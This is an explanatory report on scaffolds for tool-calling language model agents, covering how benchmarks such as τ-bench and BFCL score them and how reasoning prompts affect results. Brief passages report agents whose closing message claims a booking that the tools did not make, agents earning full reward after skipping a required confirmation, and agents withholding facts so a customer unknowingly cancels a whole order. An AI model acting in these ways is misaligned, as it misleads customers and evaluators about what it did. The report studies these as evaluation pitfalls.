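# Self-reflection and scaffolding for language model agents: tool use and user constraints

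## Tool-using agents, scaffolds and the constraints they must meet

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools and reading their results. By itself, the model takes in text and produces text. A tool is software, such as a database lookup, a web search or a payment service, that runs when the model requests it. With tools, the model can edit a file, send an email or move a passenger to another flight. Companies now use agents to write code, do research and answer customers.

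The scaffold is the layer of code and instructions between a model and its tools. Developers try to improve agents by changing the scaffold rather than the model, for instance by asking the model to write down its reasoning before each step or having a second model check a step before it takes effect. Most of this effort has gone into getting tasks done. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Preference Following in Tool Calling Language Agents* that research on tool calling has concentrated on accuracy, safety and efficiency for users in general, and has only recently turned to what a particular user wants. A scaffold that helps an agent change a booking may not help it make the change the way the customer wants, so evidence that an agent completes tasks does not establish that it follows preferences.

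### The agent loop

Suppose a customer with a morning flight from Boston to Chicago writes to an airline's agent in June, asking to move to a later flight that day and pay no more than $80. The customer chose an aisle seat in two earlier conversations, in March and April, but doesn't mention seats this time. The airline lets passengers change standard economy tickets, which this customer has, but not basic economy tickets, its cheapest kind.

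The agent's four tools come from *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), where a customer asks for a later departure on the same date and needs to keep a checked bag. `get_booking` returns the reservation and its fare conditions. `search_options` lists the other available flights. `quote_change` returns the price of a proposed change and any restrictions on it, and `commit_change` submits the change once the customer has agreed. For the airline example, `commit_change` also accepts a seat.

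Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how such a system runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An airline's agent can work the same way. The scaffold first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, from instructions (here, the airline's rules), a definition of each tool and the conversation so far. A tool definition gives the tool's name, a short description of its use and the arguments it accepts, marking which are required. The model then produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For the airline, the first call might be `get_booking(booking_id="K4T9")`.

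At this point nothing has happened in the airline's system. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, stresses that a proposal is not an executed action. The surrounding code has to validate the call and dispatch it, and sometimes has to reject or repair it. If the call is valid, the code runs the function, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. With the fare type now in its prompt, the model can request a search, and then a price for each flight it finds.

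Say there are three later flights. The 1:05 p.m. costs $140 extra and has aisle seats, the 4:40 p.m. costs $60 extra and has aisle and middle seats, and the 7:20 p.m. costs $35 extra and has only middle seats. The model offers the customer the 4:40 flight at $60 and asks for confirmation. A message without a tool call ends the turn and returns control to the customer, whose answer starts the loop again, this time with `commit_change`. This turn is short, but Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

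The model works only from its prompt and what it learned in training, so what the customer chose in March has no effect in June unless the scaffold puts it into the prompt. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, and each new prompt within a turn begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Later steps have to do without any detail the shorter version omits.

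An agent's closing message can also differ from what its tools did. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the airline example, the customer will get the seat on record after `commit_change`, even if the agent promised a different one in its last message.

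### What a scaffold changes and what training changes

Many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) one of the writers recalls publicly asking what people meant by the two words. Anthropic uses both for the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. It adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

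Guo and colleagues divide the scaffold into six parts. An observation interface turns raw signals, such as a database reply, into something the model can read. A context manager selects what enters the prompt and when. A control loop governs the order of steps, the retries and the stopping point. An action interface turns the model's output into operations that software can run. The other two parts are a store for histories, plans and files, and a layer of checks and permissions.

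The line between scaffold and model is easier to see in the notation of Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. At step t the world is in some state Sₜ, for example the airline's full database, and the agent receives a partial observation of it, Oₜ. The rest of the step runs as follows:

- Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁). The memory M combines its old contents with the new observation, the previous reasoning Z and the feedback E from the last action.
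- Zₜ ~ P_θ(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ). The model produces a piece of reasoning or a plan.
- Aₜ ~ π_θ(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ). The model chooses an action, such as a tool call, in light of that reasoning.

The action changes the world to Sₜ₊₁ and produces new feedback, and the cycle repeats. The sign ~ means the model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. The subscript θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

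Unlike training, a scaffold leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged and modifies what surrounds the model in three ways. It can change the instructions, examples and documents in the prompt. It can change the control flow, for example by asking for a plan before the first call or by allowing a second attempt. It can also add helpers, such as another model that checks calls or a search index over old conversations. The simplest arrangement and usual baseline is function calling, in which the model uses its native tool-call format with no added reasoning or checking steps.

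Prompt-based methods are temporary, as Arunkumar and colleagues put it, whereas fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) permanently changes the model's weights. An instruction deleted from the airline's prompt has no direct effect from the next conversation onward. The roles of prompting and fine-tuning are also changing. According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors into the model itself. An instruction to plan first may then add little to a model that plans anyway, which is a reason to be careful when applying results from older models to newer ones.

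### Operator policy, stated limits and user preferences

The airline's rule about basic economy is an operator policy, a rule set by the business running the agent. Such rules also exist outside benchmarks. American Airlines' *Basic Economy* page, for example, describes those fares as non-changeable and non-refundable unless the fare rules state otherwise. An operator policy can make refusal the right outcome. If the customer had held a basic economy ticket, an agent that moved the booking as asked would have failed.

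The customer also cannot waive the rule by insisting. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each carry a level of authority, and that the model should follow the instruction with higher authority when they conflict. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly distinguishes between the company, the operators who build on its models and the end users.

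The $80 ceiling, "later" and "the same day" are stated limits, which are requirements that the user gives in the original request. Simple code could check all three. For example, it could rule out the 1:05 flight because it costs $140.

The aisle seat is a user preference because this customer tends to want one but didn't mention it in today's request. *PEToolLLM* (2025) makes much the same distinction between explicit requirements in the user's instruction and implicit preferences behind the interaction history. In that history, users may have stated a preference or only acted on it. Chen and colleagues give the example of one user who mentions usually paying for flights by credit card and another who picks the credit card from a list of options. Complaints and comparisons can also reveal preferences. The airline customer has stated no preference and has only made two choices, which are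 weak evidence because there may have been no window seats left on those days.

In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) express the added difficulty by making the agent's choice of action also depend on p_u, the preferences of user u. The same request should then lead to different outcomes for different users. But the agent has to estimate p_u from past conversations and feedback, and the estimate can be wrong or missing.

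Suppose the customer accepts the 4:40 flight and the agent commits the change with seat 22B, a middle seat. The ticket was changeable, the price was within the limit, the flight leaves later on the same day, and the database matches the agent's closing message. The agent has completed the task but ignored the preference. Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern for payment, where an agent that pays by PayPal still buys the ticket even though the user prefers a credit card. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, calls one form of this "Silent Default". Asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", an agent took the app's default dates as though the user had picked them. An airline tool that assigns a seat whenever the seat argument is blank could lead to the same mistake.

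Sometimes no option meets all of a customer's requests. If the only flight with aisle seats cost $140 and was over budget, most people would expect the agent to keep to the budget and give up the aisle seat, or at least to ask. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, each simulated customer has "must-have" criteria, which they never give up, and "nice-to-have" criteria, which they will trade away. The customer also has a ranked list of seat types, which they disclose only if the agent asks. The framework in *AWARE-US* (2026) instead estimates a weight for each constraint, relaxes the least important one when no option satisfies them all, and uses weaker preferences to break ties.

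The two approaches give different results if every later flight costs more than $80. An *EVA-Bench*-style customer with a firm budget would accept no change, whereas an *AWARE-US*-style agent would work out whether the money or the date matters less. The answer should probably depend on the customer, since whether someone stated a wish doesn't show how strongly they hold it. A passenger with a bad knee may really need an aisle seat and never have said so, and someone who wrote "$80" may gladly pay $85.

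### Where each method enters the loop

The scaffold retrieves the user's preferences while assembling the prompt. Its code searches the record of earlier conversations, or a summary of them, and adds what it finds, such as a line noting that this customer has twice chosen an aisle seat. At the same stage, the scaffold adds relevant rules from the operator's documents. For example, it picks the few rules about changing a ticket from a long manual on baggage, pets and refunds, and it can select again at each turn.

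Once the prompt is ready, the scaffold can prompt the model to reason or plan before it acts. ReAct, a widely used scaffold, prompts for brief reasoning before each action. A planning scaffold prompts for the sequence of actions in advance: read the fare conditions, search, get prices, ask the customer, commit. In the notation above, both operate on Z, the step between memory and action.

In pre-execution review, the same model or a second one checks a proposed call, such as `commit_change`, against the rules and the conversation before it runs, then approves it or sends it back with an objection. Review is most useful for calls that change something. A search for the wrong date wastes a few seconds, but a reissued ticket can be expensive to undo.

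In reflection after failure, the model writes down what went wrong and uses that text when it retries a single call or, as in Reflexion, the whole task. The scaffold usually relies on external feedback to trigger reflection, such as a tool error or a correction from the customer. A benchmark can reset its database and let the agent start over, but an airline often cannot do this with a real passenger.

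The middle seat is a useful test of what each method would need in order to help with preferences.

| Method | Point in the loop | Main change to the scaffold | What it needs to avoid the middle seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference retrieval | While the scaffold assembles the prompt | Text, plus a search helper | A stored record of the earlier choices, and a search that finds it |
| Supplying relevant rules | While the scaffold assembles the prompt, at each turn if needed | Text | A rule telling the agent to check or ask about seats |
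| Reasoning or planning | Before the model proposes a call | Text, sometimes control flow | The preference already in the prompt, or a decision to ask |
| Pre-execution review | Between proposal and execution | Control flow, often a helper model | A reviewer that has the preference as well as the policy |
| Reflection after failure | After an error or a failed attempt | Control flow and text | A complaint from the customer, since the tool returns no error |

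Even when a user's preference is in the prompt, the model still has to apply it in the tool call. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. If the tool has an argument for seat type, the model can fill in "aisle" directly. If the tool requires a seat number, the model must first call another tool for the list of free seats and then choose one on the aisle. Earlier work filled arguments from standing instructions, user profiles or past calls, while *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) examines whether a model can infer a preference from calls to other functions and apply it to an argument that never appeared in the history. For example, a customer who always books the end of a row at the theatre might want an aisle seat on a plane.

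*PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates making a plan, calling tools and revising the plan after a result, because an agent can lose track of a preference at any of these stages. If the 4:40 flight sells out while the customer is deciding, the agent has to search again and keep both the $80 limit and the aisle seat in the new plan.

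## How tool-use benchmarks score an agent

Researchers test whether a scaffold helps by running the same model with and without it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The result depends on that rule as well as on the agent. The agent that put the Boston passenger in a middle seat would pass under a rule that ignores seats and fail under one that checks them.

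### One airline task from start to finish

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The benchmark simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The airline tasks share one set of tools, one policy document and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, so they differ mainly in who the customer is and what they want.

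In one task, a user simulator (a language model playing the customer) receives an instruction that the agent never sees. The customer, Mia Li, wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy and not before 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and if there are several options she wants the cheapest. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She would like to pay with her two travel certificates or, if the airline accepts only one, with the larger certificate and her credit card ending in 7447. She would rather not give her birthday, since it is already in her profile. The simulator must not volunteer anything the agent hasn't asked about.

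The agent starts with the airline's policy in its prompt and 13 tools. Six of them, including `book_reservation` and `cancel_reservation`, change the database. The policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. It also limits each reservation to one certificate and gives gold members in economy three free checked bags. The tools enforce only some of these rules. For example, `book_reservation` accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so the agent has to work out the allowance itself.

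Yao and colleagues show a successful run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent asks for Mia's user ID and trip details, then looks up her profile, which shows gold membership and certificates worth $100 and $250. It searches for direct flights and finds one at 1 a.m. for $100 and one at 6 a.m. for $121. Mia mentions that she can't leave before 11 a.m. only after the agent offers these flights. The agent then searches for one-stop flights and finds two that leave late enough, at 7 p.m. for $255 and at 6 p.m. for $261. Mia picks the cheaper one and asks to use both certificates. The agent explains that she can use only one, and she agrees to put $250 on the larger certificate and $5 on her card. After she confirms, the agent calls `book_reservation`, and the simulator ends the conversation.

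Ordinary code then compares the database with the one that the annotated solution would produce. For Mia, the annotation is a single booking with two flight numbers, her name and birth date, the $250 and $5 payments, three free bags, and no insurance. The agent may search in any order and word its messages in any way. But if it had booked the 6 p.m. connection or charged her for a bag, the two databases would differ and it would have failed.

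Some tasks also require the agent to state certain facts in its messages. One retail customer wants to know how much money she would save in each of two ways, so the code checks the agent's replies for "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the databases match and r_output is 1 if the required facts appear. Each is otherwise 0, so an agent that fails either check gets no credit.

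This method needs each task to have exactly one correct final database. If an instruction didn't say how the customer wanted to pay, the simulator might choose a different payment method on each run. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft instruction and revised the wording until they were certain it was unambiguous. As a result, the simulated customer knows every preference that affects the score. The agent has no earlier conversations to draw on, but it doesn't need them because it can ask the customer.

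The airline tasks depend more on rules than the retail tasks do. In tests first published in 2024, removing the policy from GPT-4o's prompt cut its success rate from 33% to 11% on airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on retail tasks. A scaffold that helps an agent follow written rules probably has more room to improve scores on the airline tasks.

### What τ²-bench, BFCL and ACEBench measure

Mia can only talk to the agent, but a customer with a broken phone connection usually has to do something to the phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools, half for reading the state of a simulated phone and half for changing it. If mobile data has stopped because airplane mode is on, the agent can't switch it off and has to ask the customer to check the status bar and then change the setting. Code then checks the final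 state directly, for example whether the phone has service.

The telecom tasks combine small faults from 15 groups. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the tool calls that fix it and a check that it is gone. The standard test uses 114 of the 2,285 resulting tasks, with two to nine faults each. Barres and colleagues also gave the agent all of the customer's tools and a written summary of the problem, so that it could work alone. Working alone raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, by 25 points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having to guide the customer.

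The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) first tested a narrower skill, writing a correct call. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) convert the model's output into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from each argument, and compare it with the expected call. This check doesn't require running the function, and named arguments can appear in any order. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) describes the basic tests as varying whether the model has one function or several to choose from and whether the request needs one call or several. BFCL also tests irrelevance detection, where none of the available functions suits the request and the model should make no call.

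Version 3 added multi-turn conversations and state-based grading, according to Salesforce, which worked with the Berkeley group on an audio version. In some of these conversations, the user leaves out a required argument. Ding explains in a guide to the benchmark that the model should then ask for the value rather than invent one. An agent that silently accepted an app's default dates, as in the *iPrefBench* example, would be making the mistake this test is meant to detect.

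Version 4 of BFCL, from July 2025, added web search and memory. According to LLM Reference's leaderboard page, *BFCL*, these agentic tests make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations 30%. The other 30% comes from irrelevance detection and two sets of simpler calls, at 10% each. Overall BFCL scores from 2024 and 2026 therefore measure rather different abilities.

*ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divides its tasks into three categories. "Normal" tasks test ordinary calls. "Special" tasks contain an ambiguous or incomplete request, and the model should point out the problem. "Agent" tasks take several turns in simulated phone, food-delivery and travel apps. The EvalScope toolkit grades agent tasks by the final state and separately reports how many milestones the agent reached, according to its guide to running the test, also titled *ACEBench*. The guide lists 823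 normal, 150 special and 50 agent tasks in English, so an average over all of them would mostly reflect ordinary calls.

Among the four benchmarks, a group of normal tasks called Profile comes closest to testing preferences that a user hasn't stated in the request. The model receives a profile of the user with the task, so a good score shows only that an agent can use a profile in its prompt, which is easier than finding the relevant detail in months of old conversations.

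### Counting successes over repeated runs

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of k separate runs. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the probability that the agent solves it in at least one of k runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates are:

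- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and it equals 0 when k is larger than n. The benchmark averages the estimates over all tasks.

Suppose an agent rebooks the Boston passenger correctly in 4 of 5 runs. Then pass^1 is 0.8. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five runs, and 6 of these pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. The full set of five runs includes the failure, so pass^5 is 0. Since only one run failed, every pair includes at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

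Squaring the success rate gives 0.64 for two runs instead of 0.6, and on average this estimate is too high. If the true probability of success is p, the expected value of (c/n)² is p² + p(1 − p)/n. The pair-counting estimate averages exactly p², because each pair of runs has probability p² of containing two successes. Even an unbiased estimate can be very noisy, though. An agent with a true success probability of 0.8 has about a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row, but five runs of one task can only give a pass^5 estimate of 0 or 1. A reliable estimate requires many tasks, or many more runs than k.

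Averaging over tasks also hints at where the failures are. GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks in 2024, and its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If each task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. This is useful to an airline, which can find consistent failures in testing and send those requests to a person, whereas a failure that occurs in one run out of five is easier to miss.

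A service agent needs a high pass^k because thousands of customers may make the same request, and the airline wants the agent to get it right for each of them on the first attempt. The airline can't book five trips for Mia and keep the best one. An agent with a pass@5 of 1 and a pass^5 of 0 could still be useful to a programmer, who can generate five versions of a function, test them and keep one that works.

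Reflexion and similar methods count a task as solved if a later attempt works. Their results therefore resemble pass@k, although the attempts aren't independent, since the agent reads its notes on earlier failures. Three attempts with reflection should be compared with three attempts without it, because an agent with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the task within three attempts 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the time without reflecting. An agent using reflection also needs a success signal to know when to stop, and a real airline has no annotated database to supply one.

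### Final states, reference calls and model judges

Grading by final state, as τ-bench does, gives every correct route the same score. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, say this is why recent agent benchmarks use the method. Its main drawback is the engineering work required, because the tools have to work on a real database. AppWorld, an earlier benchmark, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build.

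A final-state check can't detect a mistake that leaves the database unchanged. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full reward after skipping the confirmation the policy requires. The check also doesn't measure whether the agent respects Mia's wish not to give her birthday. The agent in the printed run asked for it, and an agent that refused to continue until she typed it would have received the same score for the same booking. In tasks where the agent should refuse, the goal is an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by doing nothing.

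The aisle seat in the Boston example would have no effect on a τ-bench score either. A τ-bench reservation has fields for the cabin, flights, passengers, payments, bags and insurance, but none for the seat, so an agent that remembered every customer's favorite seat would score the same as one that remembered none. This seriously limits the use of τ-bench results as evidence about preferences.

A benchmark can instead compare the agent's calls with a reference sequence. BFCL does this for its simpler tests, and τ²-bench has an optional check that each call in the reference solution appears somewhere in the run. This method can show whether an agent looked up the fare conditions before changing a ticket, which the final database doesn't record. But a strict match rejects an agent that reached the right result with different calls, and a check for only the required calls can miss a harmful extra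 one. A user's preference affects the grade only if it changes a call in the reference.

The third option is to have a language model judge the conversation against a rubric. Chuang and colleagues at PayPal also use a model to infer from the tool calls what the database would contain. A second model, the judge, compares this with the expected final state and the agent's expected conduct. The judge agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time.

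A judge can assess things that are only visible in the messages, such as whether the agent asked Mia for her birthday. But the rubric has to mention the birthday, and the judge can still be wrong. In the PayPal tests, GPT-5 completed 86% of tasks at its highest reasoning effort and 81% at a lower one. That five-point gap is small given that the judge may disagree with experts on nearly one case in ten. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. If a judge favored longer explanations, a scaffold that made the agent explain itself more could raise the agent's score without improving how well it did the task.

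Mia's task shows how the methods differ:

| What the agent does | Final state | Reference calls | Model judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the $261 connection, not the $255 one | Fail | Fail | Fail, if the judge compares the prices |
| Searches one-stop flights before direct ones | Pass | Fail, if the order has to match | Pass |
| Books without asking for a yes | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the rubric requires confirmation |
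| Makes Mia type her birthday | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the rubric includes her wish |

### Where scores stand in 2026

In June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks. DataLearnerAI's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard page updated on April 24, 2026, lists telecom scores of 99.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 99.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026. On average, each model fails less than one of the 114 telecom tasks per run. A scaffold can hardly improve on these scores, so a study that uses the telecom test with a current model is unlikely to find a benefit even if there is one.

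Sierra released a successor, τ³-bench, on March 18, 2026. It corrects older tasks and adds spoken conversations and a banking domain. In the banking tasks, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) describe, the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. Sierra found that models did better with a scaffold that let them search the documents freely, for example through a terminal, than with one that offered only a standard semantic search, but they also responded more slowly.

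The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the τ²-bench telecom test with τ³-bench banking in its Intelligence Index on June 16, 2026, because the newer tasks are harder and separate the leading models better. The index has since dropped the τ family. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. τ²-bench is therefore no longer a standard way to compare the newest models of late 2026.

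BFCL is still on version 4 and leaves more room for improvement. As of October 26, 2026, the top score among the 56 model variants on LLM Reference's list was 77.5, which the site recorded on April 14. The entry doesn't identify the scaffold or who ran the test, so it is hard to tell how much of the score is due to the model.

Scores from the same benchmark can also be based on different versions of the tasks and different simulated customers. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the customer. The original 2025 experiments used the tasks before those fixes, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. An agent's airline score could therefore change between the two set-ups even if its model and scaffold stayed the same.

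## Reasoning and planning before acting

Before the airline's agent calls `commit_change` for the Boston passenger, it has to check the fare rules, the customer's limits and whether the customer has said yes. A scaffold can leave the model to do this in the same step that produces the call, or it can prompt the model to write out its reasoning first, or to write a plan at the start and follow it. These prompting changes need little more than some extra text, but their effect on benchmark scores varies widely between models and tasks.

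### Function calling, Act and ReAct

Function calling, the baseline, uses the call format that the model learned in training, and the prompt has no instruction to reason. When the customer agrees to the 4:40 flight, the model's whole output can be a call to `commit_change` with the booking and the flight as arguments.

Act and ReAct do the same job in plain text. The scaffold's prompt describes the tools and sets a fixed format for the model's next action, which code then extracts from the text. Under Act, the model writes only the action. Under ReAct, it first writes a thought, such as "This is a standard economy ticket, the 4:40 costs $60, and the customer has agreed, so I can make the change." *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn of the ReAct loop as a reasoning step, an action and an observation. The thought stays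 in the history with the action and observation, so the model can read it at later steps.

A model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. After the model writes that the ticket is standard economy, its next call is more likely to fit that fact. For the same reason, a mistaken thought can lead to a mistaken call, and the thought stays in the prompt. ReAct also makes every step longer, so each step is slower and more expensive.

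Switching from function calling to ReAct changes both the format of the calls and the amount of reasoning. Act is a useful control because it uses plain text like ReAct but leaves out the thought. If Act and ReAct perform differently, the thought is probably the cause, whereas a difference between function calling and Act is probably due to the format.

### Four scaffolds on the same 15 tasks

The code for τ-bench includes these three scaffolds and a fourth, few-shot, which adds example conversations to the prompt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with each scaffold on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task, and changed nothing else. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer. The table gives the number of tasks each agent solved.

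| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models. Changing only the scaffold had the largest effect on GPT-4o, which went from 10 completed tasks to 6, a drop of 0.267 in success rate. The ranking of the models also depended on the scaffold, as GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under Act but came last under ReAct.

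Across the three models, Act solves 2 fewer tasks out of 45 than function calling, and ReAct solves 8 fewer than Act. If ReAct really is worse here, the thoughts seem to do more harm than the text format.

Fifteen tasks are too few to prove much, though. When GPT-4o switched from its best scaffold to ReAct, eight tasks changed outcome, six for the worse and two for the better. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. Even a seven-to-one split would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A score of 10 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 85%. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet's function-calling test without changing the set-up, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11.

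The same scaffold came last for all three models, which is better evidence than any single comparison. But if scaffolds made no difference, this would still happen by chance up to one time in 16.

*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about helper agents, found quite different results with open Qwen models. The table gives the average success rates over five runs of each τ-bench task.

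| Model | Airline, function calling | Airline, ReAct | Retail, function calling | Retail, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 27.6% | 32.0% | 24.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.0% | 18.4% | 32.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.6% | 30.4% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.2% | 24.4% | 19.7% | 43.5% |

Every model did better on the airline tasks with ReAct. On the retail tasks, ReAct lowered the scores of the two smaller models, raised the 32B model's score slightly and more than doubled the 72B model's, a gain far too large to be noise. The 72B model also became more consistent, with its pass^5 on retail rising from 4.3% to 20.9%.

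One possible explanation is how τ-bench handles errors. Zhang and colleagues found that its function-calling scaffold ends the attempt when the model writes a malformed call, while its ReAct scaffold does not. A model that often gets the format wrong would then fail many tasks under function calling even if it understood what the customer wanted. The retail scores hint at this problem. With function calling, the 72B model solved fewer tasks than the 4B model, which is hard to explain by ability, and with ReAct it solved more than twice as many. Testing Act, which is ReAct without the thoughts, would help settle this, but Saeidi and colleagues didn't include it.

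The kind of task could also matter. The earlier test of removing the policy showed that the airline tasks depend heavily on written rules, so a model may benefit from writing out which rule applies before it acts. All 15 tasks in the matrix came from the retail domain, where the Qwen results are also mixed.

Some of the difference probably comes from training. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to use native tool calls, so they may gain little from a text format that helps models with weaker native calling. I think error handling probably explains most of the 72B result, but the published comparisons can't separate these causes. A developer choosing between function calling and ReAct should therefore test both on the model they plan to use.

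### A thinking step in the middle of a task

ReAct requires a thought at every step and doesn't use the model's native call format. In March 2025, Anthropic described a tool called `think` that adds reasoning while keeping that format. It takes a single text argument called `thought`. According to the tool's definition, reproduced in Simon Willison's *The "think" tool*, it appends the thought to the log and doesn't obtain new information or change the database.

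Any benefit comes from the text the model writes when it calls the tool. For example, after `quote_change` returns a price of $60, the airline's agent could call `think` to compare the price with the customer's limit and the fare with the airline's rules. The model chooses when to call `think`, so it can skip it when it only needs to look up a booking.

Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the airline tasks, the tool raised the success rate from 37.0% to 57.0% when the prompt also included examples of how to reason about customers' requests, and helped less without them. On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%. The improvements held up to pass^5, so the agent also became more consistent.

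The 20-point gain on the airline tasks isn't all due to the tool. Anthropic's comparison didn't test the examples without the tool, and good examples may help a model apply a complicated policy wherever it does its reasoning. Anthropic also found no benefit from the tool when a task needed only a single call or several parallel calls, or when the agent had few constraints to follow.

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making an agent think before every step. They ran five models three times on each task, using τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and phone tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox. Forced thinking lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 comparisons. On the retail tasks, the rate fell by four to eight percentage points for four of the five models. The airline results were less consistent. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 43% to 35%,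 while GPT-4.1's rose from 44% to 52%. With 150 airline runs per setting, a difference of eight points could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues suspect that an agent that reasons privately may not tell the customer something they need to know. In one retail task, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose from a pending order, but the shop can cancel only the whole order. Without a private thinking step, GPT-4o explains this, and the customer decides not to cancel. With the step, it writes a private note about the request and then asks the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling. The customer confirms without knowing that the whole order will be cancelled.

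The Boston passenger could end up in a middle seat in the same way. An agent might note privately that it is about to book 22B and ask the customer only about the $60 charge. If it also told the customer that 22B is a middle seat, the customer could object, even if the agent had no record of the earlier choices.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues took tasks that an agent had failed with forced thinking but solved at least once without it. They rewrote the agent's last message before its first change to the database, adding information that the customer had received in the successful run, and let the conversation continue. When the agent's first change had been wrong, adding this information corrected it 11.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% when the message was made longer without the information. But the agent completed the task at nearly the same rate in both cases, 20.3% with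 the added information and 19.0% with only the longer message. Missing information probably explains some wrong actions, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the failed tasks.

Li and colleagues found that a simpler remedy worked better: instructing the agent to tell the customer about relevant facts, limits, options and consequences before asking for a decision. GPT-4o's combined retail and airline score was 57.8% with neither this instruction nor forced thinking. Forced thinking alone lowered the score to 52.3%, adding the instruction brought it back to 57.6%, and the instruction alone raised it to 60.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the instruction reversed a little over half of the drop caused by forced thinking.

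A thinking step can also help when there is no customer to inform. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a scaffold on visual puzzles whose prompts contain the whole problem. Removing a `think` scratchpad lowered pass@2 from 57.5% to 51.75%, but also cut the cost by 32%.

### Reasoning that the model does unprompted

Many newer models reason before they answer, even when the scaffold does not tell them to. Their developers train them to generate a private chain of reasoning, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to correct results. Because this ability is in the model's weights, the scaffold can at most turn it on or off or set how much the model reasons.

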